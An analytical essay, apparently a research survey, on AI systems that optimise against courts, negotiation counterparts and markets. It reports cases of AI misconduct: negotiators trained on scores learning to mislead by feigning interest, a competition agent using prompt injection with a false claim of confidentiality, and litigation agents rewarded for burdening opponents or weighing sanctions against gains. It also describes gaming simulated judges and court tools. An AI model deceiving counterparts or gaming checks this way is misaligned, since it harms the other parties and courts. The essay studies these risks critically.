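They found no statistically significant link between the score and the outcome. They suggested that the merits may outweigh style on appeal, and that judges can comfortably read anything lawyers write. They also had little variation to work with, since the average scores for the groups of lawyers all fell between about 33 and 36 on a 0-to-100 scale.

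Feldman used a broader measure and far more briefs, 9,498 from Supreme Court cases between 1946 and 2013. His index combined passive verbs, wordiness, lively language, sentence length and tone. The chance of winning was about 20% higher at the top of the index than at the bottom. By the model's coefficients, this is roughly the advantage a party has from bringing the case to the Court. Few lawyers could move from one end of the index to the other.

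Better-written briefs also tended to have more of their wording reappear in the Court's opinion. On average, opinions shared 10.3% of their language with the 100 best-written briefs and 5.7% with the 100 worst. A client who expects to return to court may value that influence even after losing, so a developer who wants a world-directed system has to decide which effects on the court to count.

Seven years later, *Does Quality Matter?* (Corley and Feldman, 2023) reported a different result for writing. The study covered 489 Supreme Court cases from 1970 to 1994 and controlled for the quality of the oral arguments, using the grades that Justice Harry Blackmun gave the lawyers in his notes. The justices' votes were associated with the number of Supreme Court precedents in a brief, but not with its score from BriefCatch, an editing program for lawyers. A justice had a 0.620 probability of voting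 for the party that brought the case when every factor was at its average, and a 0.687 probability when that party's lead in precedents was one standard deviation above average, or about 20 cases. The two findings on writing may be compatible, because the earlier study didn't control for oral argument and the later study's smaller sample could have missed a modest effect.

Writing may matter more in trial courts, where the facts are less settled. Researchers compared the readability of opposing briefs in 327 summary judgment motions, using a score built from 50 measures. The party asking for judgment had an estimated 42% chance of winning when its brief was four standard deviations less readable than its opponent's, and an 85% chance when its brief was four standard deviations more readable. Those are the extremes; a lead of one standard deviation raised the party's chance from about 67%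 to 72%. The link held after the researchers allowed for the lawyers' experience, the size of their firms and their previous appearances before the judge. It was clear in federal courts, but in state courts it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Tippett and colleagues compared writing with legal research by training programs to predict the results of summary judgment motions in 444 federal employment cases from the text of the briefs. Average sentence length contributed nothing to the predictions. The most useful feature of a brief's citations was how often other briefs citing the same cases had won. A combination of citation measures scored 0.477 on an accuracy scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

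A program given only the side that wrote each brief scores 0.481, because employers filed 98% of the motions and judges granted 76% of them. The two sides also tend to cite different cases, so the citation measures probably work partly by revealing who wrote the brief. Within each side, the best scores were 0.177 for the parties asking for judgment and 0.189 for those opposing it. Citations still carried some information, but much less than the score for both sides combined suggests. Parties opposing a motion did better when they cited the same cases as their opponents, so engaging with adverse law may help a client as well as satisfy the duty of candour.

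All five studies are observational. Nobody randomly assigned good and bad briefs to similar cases, so strong cases may simply produce better briefs. One of the most predictive citations in the employment cases was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, which held that a personality conflict with a supervisor can be a legitimate reason for dismissal. The warehouse company can make good use of that case only if there was such a conflict. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to separate the merits of a case from the lawyers' skill by analysing the text.

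This is a practical problem for any system built to maximise predicted wins, because it will act on whatever correlations the prediction contains. A program trained on Corley and Feldman's data could raise a hopeless brief's predicted chance of winning by adding 20 precedents. Grading a brief on whether it cites the relevant binding cases and describes them correctly rewards the research itself.

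On this evidence, a client probably loses little by having a system write to a good rubric, so long as the rubric covers legal research. The link between style and results is modest and inconsistent. Research seems to matter more, and a checker can compare the research with the law without knowing how the judge reacted. But none of these studies measured how well lawyers tailored their briefs to a particular judge, so we can't infer from them how much a system might gain by doing that.

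### AI drafts and simulated justices

Woo and colleagues tested models on three tasks in drafting Supreme Court briefs: writing a section heading, supplying an argument missing from the table of contents, and finding a case to support a passage. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the two writing tasks from 1 to 5, using a rubric the researchers had based on guides to brief writing. Headings by another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, averaged 4.3, while the lawyers' own headings averaged 4.0 even after the researchers had removed the weakest. On briefs published after the models' training had ended, GPT-4o again averaged 4.3 and the lawyers 3.5. The grader may have favoured a model from the same company, but this can't explain much of the gap, since a model from Meta averaged 4.2 in the main test.

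It's less clear that the grader's standards were right. The researchers also asked human experts for ratings, but the experts often disagreed, and the researchers suspected some of using AI. One of the researchers then reviewed all the anonymised ratings, and gave the o3-mini grader's assessments of headings an average of 4.6 out of 5 and the human experts' assessments averages between 2.4 and 4.2. This is some reason to prefer a rubric to expert approval, though it rests on one person's opinion.

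The experiment also showed that imitating lawyers can make a model worse at satisfying a rubric. When the researchers trained models further on lawyers' headings, the models scored about 6% lower on average than when they were only given instructions.

The systems did worst at finding cases, which the outcome studies suggest is more important than phrasing. The best search method put the correct case among its top five results 31.5% of the time. In most of the failures the researchers reviewed, the search found another case on the same topic. These were specialised search programs, several of them years old, so the figure is weak evidence of what a current AI agent with access to a legal database can do.

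Other researchers have begun to simulate the judge. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI could run moot courts, the practice hearings in which lawyers prepare for a judge's questions. They used transcripts from 62 Supreme Court cases argued in 2024. Given the facts, the legal question, the exchange so far and the name of the next justice to speak, a model had to produce what that justice would say. Some versions also received a profile of the justice's philosophy and political leaning. Others could search the case files and look up the justice's past votes.

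After many simulated questions, five of the eight simulators had touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. When a question had to address every part of an issue, the best simulator covered only 41%. The researchers also showed people pairs of questions and asked which was more realistic. The best simulator had a win rate of 55.6%, compared with 41.1% for the justices' real remarks. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that the program outperformed the Court, because real justices also make procedural remarks, which look dull beside a pointed legal question. But the result is a reason for caution about using approval as a score, since people rated the best simulator's questions as more realistic than the justices' own remarks.

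The researchers built the simulators to help lawyers practise. A developer could also use one to choose among many drafts of a brief written by a program, based on the judge's likely response. The simulators predict questions, not votes, but justices tend to ask more questions of the side they later vote against, according to research that Corley and Feldman summarise.

However, these simulators would be poor judges to optimise against. Zhang and colleagues tested them with advocates who suddenly conceded the case and argued for the other side, or who provoked a justice with political talking points. The simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time. A program searching for briefs that satisfy them would probably find many that a real justice would reject. The researchers used models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may object more often.

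The developer could also use the simulator without rewarding influence. The simulator could generate the questions a justice is likely to ask, and a grader could score the brief on whether it answers each one accurately. The drafting system would then use knowledge of the justice to decide what the brief should cover, but would not be rewarded for the ruling. This would probably give the client much of the benefit of a tailored brief, though nobody has measured how much.

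### When courts use AI to read briefs

Zhang and colleagues observe that lawyers increasingly use AI tools in their filings. Woo and colleagues mention an attorney who submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented. They also worry that models could encourage lawyers to write misleading briefs, in breach of their professional duty of honesty.

Courts could use AI to check what lawyers send them. Tippett and colleagues propose a free tool that would read a brief, find the cases that other lawyers have cited in reply to similar briefs, and rank those cases by how often the briefs citing them won. They suggest that judges and their clerks could also use it to check whether the parties had left out relevant law. Omissions would then be easier to catch, and lawyers would benefit more often from being candid.

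But if a court relied on such a tool, a drafting system could test thousands of drafts on it before filing one, because the tool would be free. Researchers trained a program to beat a fixed copy of DORA in much the same way. The tool's ranking is world-directed, since it estimates which citations win, although it averages over many judges rather than predicting any one of them. The tool could also have unplanned effects on the courts over time. Tippett and colleagues warn that it might keep recommending old winning cases, so lawyers who relied on it would miss newer ones and the law would develop more slowly.

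### Training on the outcome of a simulated case

*LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) trained a system on the results of simulated litigation. A plaintiff and a defendant take turns choosing from 13 kinds of move, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle, but neither writes a brief. Coded rules determine which moves are available and what they cost each side. The judge is a set of probabilities. A permissive judge has a grant rate of 65% and is fairly unlikely to impose sanctions (penalties for misconduct), while a strict one has a grant rate of 35% and is much more likely to impose them.

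In its general form, the reward at each step is

w₁ · (opponent's cost) + w₂ · (delay) + w₃ · (outcome) − w₄ · (sanctions),

where the weights w set how much each item counts. In the version that Badhe used for training, the system earned 0.20 points for each unit of burden it added to its opponent and lost 0.01 for each unit of its own cost or burden. A win for the plaintiff added 5 points at the end, and a win for the defendant subtracted 5. Putting 25 units of burden on the opponent was therefore worth as much as the bonus for winning.

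Badhe compared four systems for choosing moves. The first was trained with reinforcement learning. The second learned to choose a general tactic and asked GPT-4o for a specific move to carry it out. The third asked GPT-4o what to do, and the fourth followed hand-written rules. The win rates below count a settlement as half a win. The ratings come from a league in which every system played every other, and a higher rating is better.

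| System | Win rate | Rating in the league |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.742 | −97.6 |
| Learned tactics with GPT-4o | 0.571 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.433 | 95.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.254 | −97.9 |

The two measures disagree about the reinforcement-learning system, which had the highest win rate but almost the same rating as the hand-written rules. Badhe's comparison of individual pairs agrees with the ratings, since the system had an advantage only over the hand-written rules. Those rules were also its only opponent in training, over 300 games. The system may have learned to beat one weak opponent without becoming good at litigation, which is a familiar risk of training a best response. The ratings aren't reliable as exact measurements either. Taken literally, a gap of almost 200 points on this scale means that the lower-rated system would practically never win, which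 is hard to reconcile with the win rates.

Badhe also reports that the systems found sequences of individually permitted moves that together caused harm by raising the other side's costs or putting it under time pressure. This is weaker evidence about training on wins than it might appear, because the reward directly included the burden on the opponent. The exploitation measure also flagged at least 95% of the games for all four systems, including the one with hand-written rules, so it can't show that training caused the behaviour. The system with hand-written rules had by far the highest exploitation scores but the lowest win rate, which suggests that burdening the opponent did not reliably help a system win. The simulation is highly simplified, and GPT-4o is well behind current models.

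Still, a system trained on this reward formula may treat a rule differently from a lawyer. The formula subtracts a penalty for sanctions, so misconduct can raise the expected reward when its benefits exceed the expected penalty. That penalty is smaller before a judge who rarely imposes sanctions, even though a lawyer owes every judge the same duty of candour.

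## Negotiation: offers that depend on the other side's replies

Most lawsuits settle before a judge rules on them. In settlement talks, as in the sale of a car, the two sides decide the result themselves, and an offer takes effect only if the other side accepts it. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

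Each side in a negotiation has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept. For a seller, this is the lowest price she would take, and for a buyer, the highest price he would pay. If the buyer's figure is higher than the seller's, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and they bargain over which one to settle on. Both usually hide their own figure and try to guess the other's.

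### One seller, two beliefs

Suppose a dealer can supply a machine at a cost of 20 and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at price p. The buyer accepts if p is no higher than v, his reservation value. The dealer's expected profit is

(p − 20) · P(v ≥ p).

At first, the dealer knows only that v is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The chance of a sale at price p is (100 − p)/100, and her expected profit is highest at a price of 60, halfway between 20 and 100. The buyer refuses that price 60% of the time, and the dealer earns 40 the rest of the time, for an average of 16.

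Then she learns that the buyer's old machine has broken down, so v must lie between 70 and 100. She is now certain to sell at any price up to 70. Above 70, the risk of losing the sale outweighs the gain from a higher price, so her best price is 70, for a profit of 50, compared with 40 at her old price of 60. She should charge more only because her belief about the buyer has changed.

| Dealer's method | Expected profit if v is between 0 and 100 | Expected profit if v is between 70 and 100 |
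|---|---|---|
| Charge cost plus 50% (a price of 30) | 7 | 10 |
| Charge 60 | 16 | 40 |
| Charge 70 | 15 | 50 |
| Learn v and charge exactly that | 32 | 65 |

Charging cost plus 50% is an output-directed rule, since a checker can confirm the price from the dealer's invoices without knowing anything about the buyer. It gives up more than half of the available profit in one case and four fifths in the other. A developer could do better with a rule that sets the price at the average of recent comparable sales. This rule relies on how past buyers responded, just as the craft standards for briefs rely on how past judges responded, and it works as long as the next buyer resembles the past ones. Preparing for the worst doesn't help, because the buyer can refuse any price.

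Beliefs about v can also be wrong. If v actually lies between 0 and 60, a price of 60 or 70 almost never leads to a sale, and the crude cost-plus rule earns more than either, with an average profit of 5.

Knowing v exactly would double the dealer's profit in the first case, so she has a strong reason to get the buyer to reveal it. She also has a reason to change it. If her sales talk adds 10 to whatever the buyer thinks the machine is worth, the range becomes 80 to 110, the best price rises to 80 and her profit rises to 60. The formula gives the same price and profit whether or not the talk was true. A single offer without conversation gives her little chance to learn or change v, but most negotiations involve conversation.

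### Imitating negotiators and pursuing a score

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early experiment with negotiating in ordinary language, compared the two kinds of training directly. The researchers collected 5,808 online negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had a private value for each item, with all the items together worth 10, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers then trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily.

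The researchers then tried two ways to make the network pursue points. In the first, the network practised against a fixed copy of the imitation-trained network and received its score in each deal as a reward. The second method required no further training. At each turn, the system drafted ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the message with the highest average score. It thus used a response model to choose its output, much as Cicero's planner used its predictions to choose moves.

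| System | Its score against the imitation-trained network | Its score against people | People's score against it | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained on its score | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Choosing by simulated replies | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The system that combined both methods outscored its human partners, which Lewis and colleagues counted in its favour. A client would care more about the third column, where the same system earned slightly less than the plain imitator because more than two in five of its negotiations ended without a deal. It often repeated the same demand in new words, and the simulated partner tended to give in, whereas people often preferred to take nothing. BRBot, the Diplomacy program trained to beat a model of human players, had a similar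 weakness. The system that chose by simulating replies, without the extra training, earned the most for the client, though only half a point more than the imitator.

The systems that pursued points also learned to mislead. In one conversation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the system, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, as though it wanted the books. When the person refused, it conceded the books and the ball, kept both hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the person scored 6. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this. Nobody programmed the tactic. The people in the training data were generally honest, so the imitation-trained network would rarely have produced it, but a search for high scores favours it.

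The system also began some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from the data, where such openings usually came at the end of a conversation and drew no further haggling. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that feigned interest can come from the objective alone, in a system with very little general ability.

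### Warmth and dominance

AI negotiators, like people, can walk away from a stubborn opponent. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues ran a competition in which entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents negotiated with one another in scenarios ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. MIT Sloan puts the number of negotiations at over 180,000, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives the exact figure as 182,812, with instructions written by 286 people.

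The researchers rated the agents on warmth (a friendly and sympathetic manner) and dominance. Warm agents tended to do better on every main measure, including the number of deals they reached. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of a deal. One entrant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim much value.

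Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", combined the two qualities. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned from listening to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and satisfying its counterparts. Its friendliness was meant to get a better deal, so the objective behind it was world-directed. Still, a developer could get some of the benefit with an output-directed score, because a checker can mark a message for courtesy and useful questions without predicting the reply. It is hard to say how much, because the competition found only associations, and the people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions overall.

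An agent called "Inject+Voss" made the most direct attempt to obtain a counterpart's reservation value. It sent what looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list three offers from its opening position to its best and final one. It added that the answers "will not be visible to me", which was false. This is prompt injection, which means putting commands to a language model in text that the model is only supposed to read. The agent did very well at claiming value but ranked near the bottom for counterpart satisfaction. The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation instead. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked out its own aims, how important each issue was and when it should walk away.

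These negotiations date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may be harder to trick. Ruthlessness seems more likely to remain a disadvantage, because people walked away from Lewis and colleagues' systems for much the same reason.

### Does a stronger model get better terms?

Unlike the MIT competition, which varied the instructions, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied the model, in a market for people's real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them on the office messaging system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.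 In the copy whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when it sold to another Opus agent. These averages may cover different goods, so the $5.55 gap probably overstates what the weaker buyer cost its owner. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two copies of the market. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12.

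The people with weaker agents didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

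Anthropic didn't isolate what Opus did better. Opus may have predicted its counterparts more accurately or simply opened with higher prices. In one of the markets, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. In another, Haiku listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

Liang and Xu found that the case for always hiring the strongest available agent, which Project Deal might seem to support, is weaker when the two sides use models from different companies. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response given its beliefs, which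 it updates from the offers it sees.

The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, before counting the cost of delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. The stronger models captured more of the joint gain and made fewer serious errors. Agents in the weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none in the strongest. A client can guard against accepting such a contract by checking the terms against its own costs and forecasts, which doesn't require modelling the other side.

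How the two sides divided the gain depended more on which company had made the models than on the models' general ability. When two models from the same company bargained, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Among OpenAI's models, though, the stronger one did better. Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 took 37.9% of the gain as buyer and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. All the agents in Project Deal came from one company, so its results are compatible with these.

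Patience had a bigger influence than either. Each prompt stated how quickly a deal lost value with delay, and these figures explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. An owner who needs a quick deal can therefore tell an agent to bargain as if there were plenty of time. Both agents knew the stated figures, so this instruction would presumably work partly by changing what the other side expected.

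Newer models have since replaced most of those in both experiments. Liang and Xu expect the general patterns to outlast particular versions, but expect the way each company's models bargain to change as the company updates them. A figure such as Qwen's 27% could soon be out of date.

### Knowing what the other side wants

None of these experiments separates knowledge of the counterpart from general skill. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by giving agents that knowledge directly. Two agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery date, warranty and colour. The researchers gave each agent random preferences over these terms. In some negotiations, they also gave one or both agents a ranked list of what the other side cared about, with advice to use it as leverage. Scores run from 0, the point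 at which an agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

The dealer with the machine gained 10 from learning about her buyer. Here, when only the seller had the information, the seller's score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The fall is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign of the gain the information should have brought. The scores also appear to leave out failed negotiations. If those count as zero, the seller's score falls from about 0.39 without the information to 0.31 with it, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56. Counted this way, the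 information helped neither side, because it led to more failed negotiations.

Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents had understood what they were told. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' statements about the other side's main priorities were correct. But sellers moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way. The first price that either side named predicted the final price well, while the agents' real preferences about price hardly predicted it.

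The researchers then required both agents to state a trade before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand. When both sides were informed, the requirement left the seller's score almost unchanged and raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%. The agents could each propose a sensible trade that undid the other's. For example, one buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller responded by offering accessories in exchange for cutting the allowance to $5,000.

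The prompts may have caused some of the accommodation, because they told every agent that making a deal was important and that any deal above its walk-away point was better than none. The main results came from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In a repeat with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer, by 0.070, but not the seller. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may be better at using what they know to make demands. Cosentino and colleagues also mention earlier research in which language models exploited private information when they bargained over price alone, so the weakness may be limited to deals with many terms.

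### Programs that estimate the other side's limits

A conventional program can be built to do what those language models failed to do. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a freight negotiation tournament among nine such programs. Each played both as a shipper, who needs goods moved, and as a carrier, who moves them. Every shipper bargained with every carrier at once. A matching procedure then paired shippers with carriers, so a carrier that had agreed on a price could still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

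One of the strongest programs, OPT2, fits a straight line to the counterpart's past offers and extends it to estimate what the counterpart will accept next. Like the dealer, it then offers the price with the highest expected value, but it updates its estimate as the talks go on. The simplest program opens at a fixed position and makes smaller and smaller concessions. As the carrier in a balanced market, OPT2 earned an average of $83.50 above the reference price per negotiation, while the simple program lost $45.80. As the shipper, the simple program averaged $1,094 and OPT2 $1,056, which was not a significant difference.

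A third program, ML2, learned by imitating OPT2's offers, with a separate component that decided when to accept. It averaged $98.50 as a carrier, which was not statistically different from OPT2's average. ML2 reproduces OPT2's choices without making OPT2's estimate of the chance that the counterpart will accept. An imitation-trained system can therefore keep much of the benefit of response modelling without doing the modelling itself, at least while its counterparts behave like those in its training examples. It also copies whatever the imitated program did to influence its counterparts.

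Another program shows a risk of training on outcomes. It learned by reinforcement in isolated negotiations and was rewarded only for closing deals at a good price. When carriers were scarce, it earned more than any other carrier. When shippers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, its match rate fell from 62% in the balanced market to 16%, because it had learned how a shipper responds to an offer without learning that the shipper might prefer another carrier's.

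de Avila-Armenta and colleagues entered nine language models as well. Against OPT2 and ML2 these lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a significant margin and won none. The models were open ones with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from older generations. They ran on a single workstation, where one of the three largest, a DeepSeek model, missed the time limit on nearly every call. This is weak evidence about current models. The researchers also work for a company that develops negotiation software for freight, as they disclose.

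In some settings a program can ignore its opponent and still win. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe a strategy called MiCRO that uses no learning or opponent modelling. It beat the strongest entrants from four editions of an annual competition for negotiating programs, because the test problems had regularities that made a more elaborate approach unnecessary.

A response model helps a negotiator judge when to risk a refusal. The dealer's best price of 60 is refused more often than it is accepted, so a negotiator that tried to avoid refusals would never charge it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built Bayesian agents in multiplayer bargaining games. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that the others often rejected, yet they gained the most. The language models were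 more conservative and gained about as much as people did.

A refusal does little harm in such games if the player can simply propose something else. It does more harm when a counterpart takes offence and leaves, or when a rival is waiting. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show that a negotiator did well. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) found this in a simulation of trade talks between six countries. A language model with plain prompting reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 for the economic results. An agent that kept profiles of its opponents, remembered past deals and learned from how they turned out scored 68.8. The comparison changes all of these at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the profiles.

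The evidence supports using response models in negotiation, but less strongly than the dealer's example suggests. These models help when their predictions are roughly right and the agent uses them to ask for more, as OPT2 did in the carrier role. An agent that knows the buyer's priorities and just grants them would do better not knowing them. For routine purchases with many comparable past deals, a sensible price rule, a walk-away point and a polite manner may get a client most of what is available. Modelling the individual counterpart is easier to justify for unusual goods and large contracts, where past deals are a poor guide.

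### Bluffing and misrepresentation

A litigator owes the judge candour, but a negotiator isn't expected to reveal a reservation value. In the United States, it is generally legal to bluff about how far a party is prepared to go. But if a false statement of material fact induces the other side to sign, they may be able to cancel the contract or sue. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly prohibit lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to the other side, though statements about the price or settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of fact.

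So the dealer may say that she won't go below 80 when she would take 70, but not that another buyer has offered 80 when nobody has. The 2017 system's demand for books it didn't want looks like an ordinary bluff. "Inject+Voss" falsely claimed that it wouldn't see the other agent's answers, which looks much more like misrepresentation because that fact mattered. It's unclear how a court would treat a lie that one program tells another, and Anthropic notes that legal frameworks for AI agents that make deals for people don't yet exist.

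An objective that counts only profit gives no weight to this line, so the developer has to add it. The developer can have every factual claim in a message checked against the client's records before the agent sends it, or let the agents exchange only numbers, which leaves them free to open high but unable to invent a rival bidder. Liang and Xu tried numbers alone to see what the conversation contributed. The agents could still bargain, and the ranking of the three companies by buyer's share stayed the same, but the shares changed. When GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Conversation had helped the seller in that case, though the figures don't show whether it did so by informing the buyer or by misleading it.

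## Trading: prices that react to the trade

A trader in a busy market can nearly always complete a purchase, unlike a negotiator, who may get no deal after asking for too much. But buying tends to push the price up, so a large purchase can cost more than the asset is worth. An AI system working for an investment fund might produce two different outputs: a forecast of what an asset is worth, and an order to buy or sell a certain amount of it.

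Suppose a company is closing down, and each share will soon pay its owner an equal part of what remains after the debts. A fund's AI system can estimate the payout from the accounts, and the fund can later score the estimate by its squared error, the square of its difference from the actual payout. The payout doesn't depend on who owns the shares or what they paid, so the system can't improve its score by influencing other traders. Its objective is output-directed, but it would not be if the system forecast tomorrow's share price instead, because the fund's own purchases could push the price towards the forecast, as in Byrnes's example of people who trade on an algorithm's guesses.

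The size of an order has no correct answer of this kind. If the fund estimates that a share is worth $110 and the price is $100, it should buy, but the right number of shares depends on how the price reacts to the order. If the price never reacted, a fund that didn't mind risk should buy every share it could. A security strategy doesn't help here, because any order could lose money, so a fund that used one would never trade.

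Trading firms often separate forecasting from execution. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes a research team that produces forecasts and an execution team that turns them into orders. Only the execution team needs a model of how prices respond to the firm's orders, and that model can be very simple.

### Kyle's model of price impact

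The standard account of how prices react to orders comes from the economist Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). Its simplest version has a single round of trading. An informed trader knows the payout v and orders x shares, where a negative x is a sale. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the payout, such as a need for cash, and their orders add up to a random amount u. Market makers, the firms that take the other side of these orders, then set the price. They see only the total order, y = x + u, so they can't tell how much of it came from the informed trader. Competition keeps their average profit at zero, which means that the price equals their best estimate of the payout:

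p = E[v | y].

Before trading starts, the market makers expect a payout of p₀, with a standard deviation of σ_v. The noise orders average zero, with a standard deviation of σ_u. The payout and the noise orders are normally distributed and independent of each other.

Kyle looked for an equilibrium in which the price rises in a straight line with the total order:

p = p₀ + λy.

Here λ is the price impact, the amount by which each extra share moves the price. The informed trader can't predict the noise orders, which average zero, and so expects to pay p₀ + λx per share. The expected profit is

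(v − p₀ − λx) · x.

This profit first rises and then falls as the order grows, and it peaks where v − p₀ − 2λx = 0. The best order is therefore

x = β(v − p₀), where β = 1/(2λ).

The market makers know that the trader follows a rule of this form. To estimate v from y, they divide the covariance of v and y by the variance of y, which gives

λ = βσ_v² / (β²σ_v² + σ_u²).

Substituting β = 1/(2λ) and solving the equation gives the two equilibrium coefficients:

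λ = σ_v / (2σ_u) and β = σ_u / σ_v.

Price impact is high when the payout is very uncertain, because market makers can then lose more to a trader who knows it. It is low when noise traders are active, because an order then reveals less about the payout.

For the company that is closing down, suppose p₀ is $100, σ_v is $10 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then λ is 0.005, so each share moves the price by half a cent, and β is 100. A trader who knows the payout will be $110 should order 100 × 10 = 1,000 shares.

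| Shares ordered | Expected price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $105 | $5,000 |
| 2,000 | $110 | $0 |
| 3,000 | $115 | −$15,000 |

The forecast is exactly right in every row, but the result ranges from a good profit to a heavy loss. A trader who thought λ was half its true value would order 2,000 shares and earn nothing. One who thought it was double would order 500 and still earn three quarters of the maximum, so it's safer to overestimate price impact than underestimate it.

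Forecasts are rarely exact. If the trader has only an estimate f and puts it into the same order rule, the expected profit for a true payout v is

[(v − p₀)² − (v − f)²] / (4λ).

The second squared term is the forecast's squared error. In the example, an error of $1 costs the trader $50 and an error of $6 costs $1,800. A developer who trains the forecaster only to reduce its squared error therefore also raises the fund's profit as much as a forecaster can, at least while λ stays fixed. The forecaster doesn't need a reward for profit or any knowledge of the market makers. Real prices don't react exactly linearly, so the match between accuracy and profit won't be exact, but this is still a good case for keeping the two jobs separate.

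The execution system needs λ, which a fund can estimate by comparing its past orders with the price changes that followed. This response model describes the market as a whole rather than any particular market maker. Some traders don't need such a model. According to Duke University's lecture slides on Kyle's model (2025), it may be reasonable to assume that even big hedge funds have a negligible effect on the price of a heavily traded share such as Apple's, but not on the price of a small company's rarely traded shares.

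Kyle's trader takes the market makers' pricing rule as given. In this model, a fund that traded every day would gain nothing by ordering less to make market makers less wary of large orders. If the trader halved every order, λ would fall to 0.004 once the market makers noticed, but the average profit would fall from $5,000 to $4,000. So a system can take its counterparts' responses into account when choosing its orders, yet have no reason to change how they respond. This conclusion assumes that the trader is honest and alone.

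### Concealing an order and faking one

Kyle's trader profits by concealing information. The noise orders hide the trader's own order, and by stopping at 1,000 shares the trader lets the price move only halfway to the payout. In the longer version of the model, with many rounds of trading, the trader reveals the information gradually. Real funds do something similar when they split a large purchase into small orders over a day. Each of these orders is genuine, so anyone who sees them and infers that somebody wants to buy is right.

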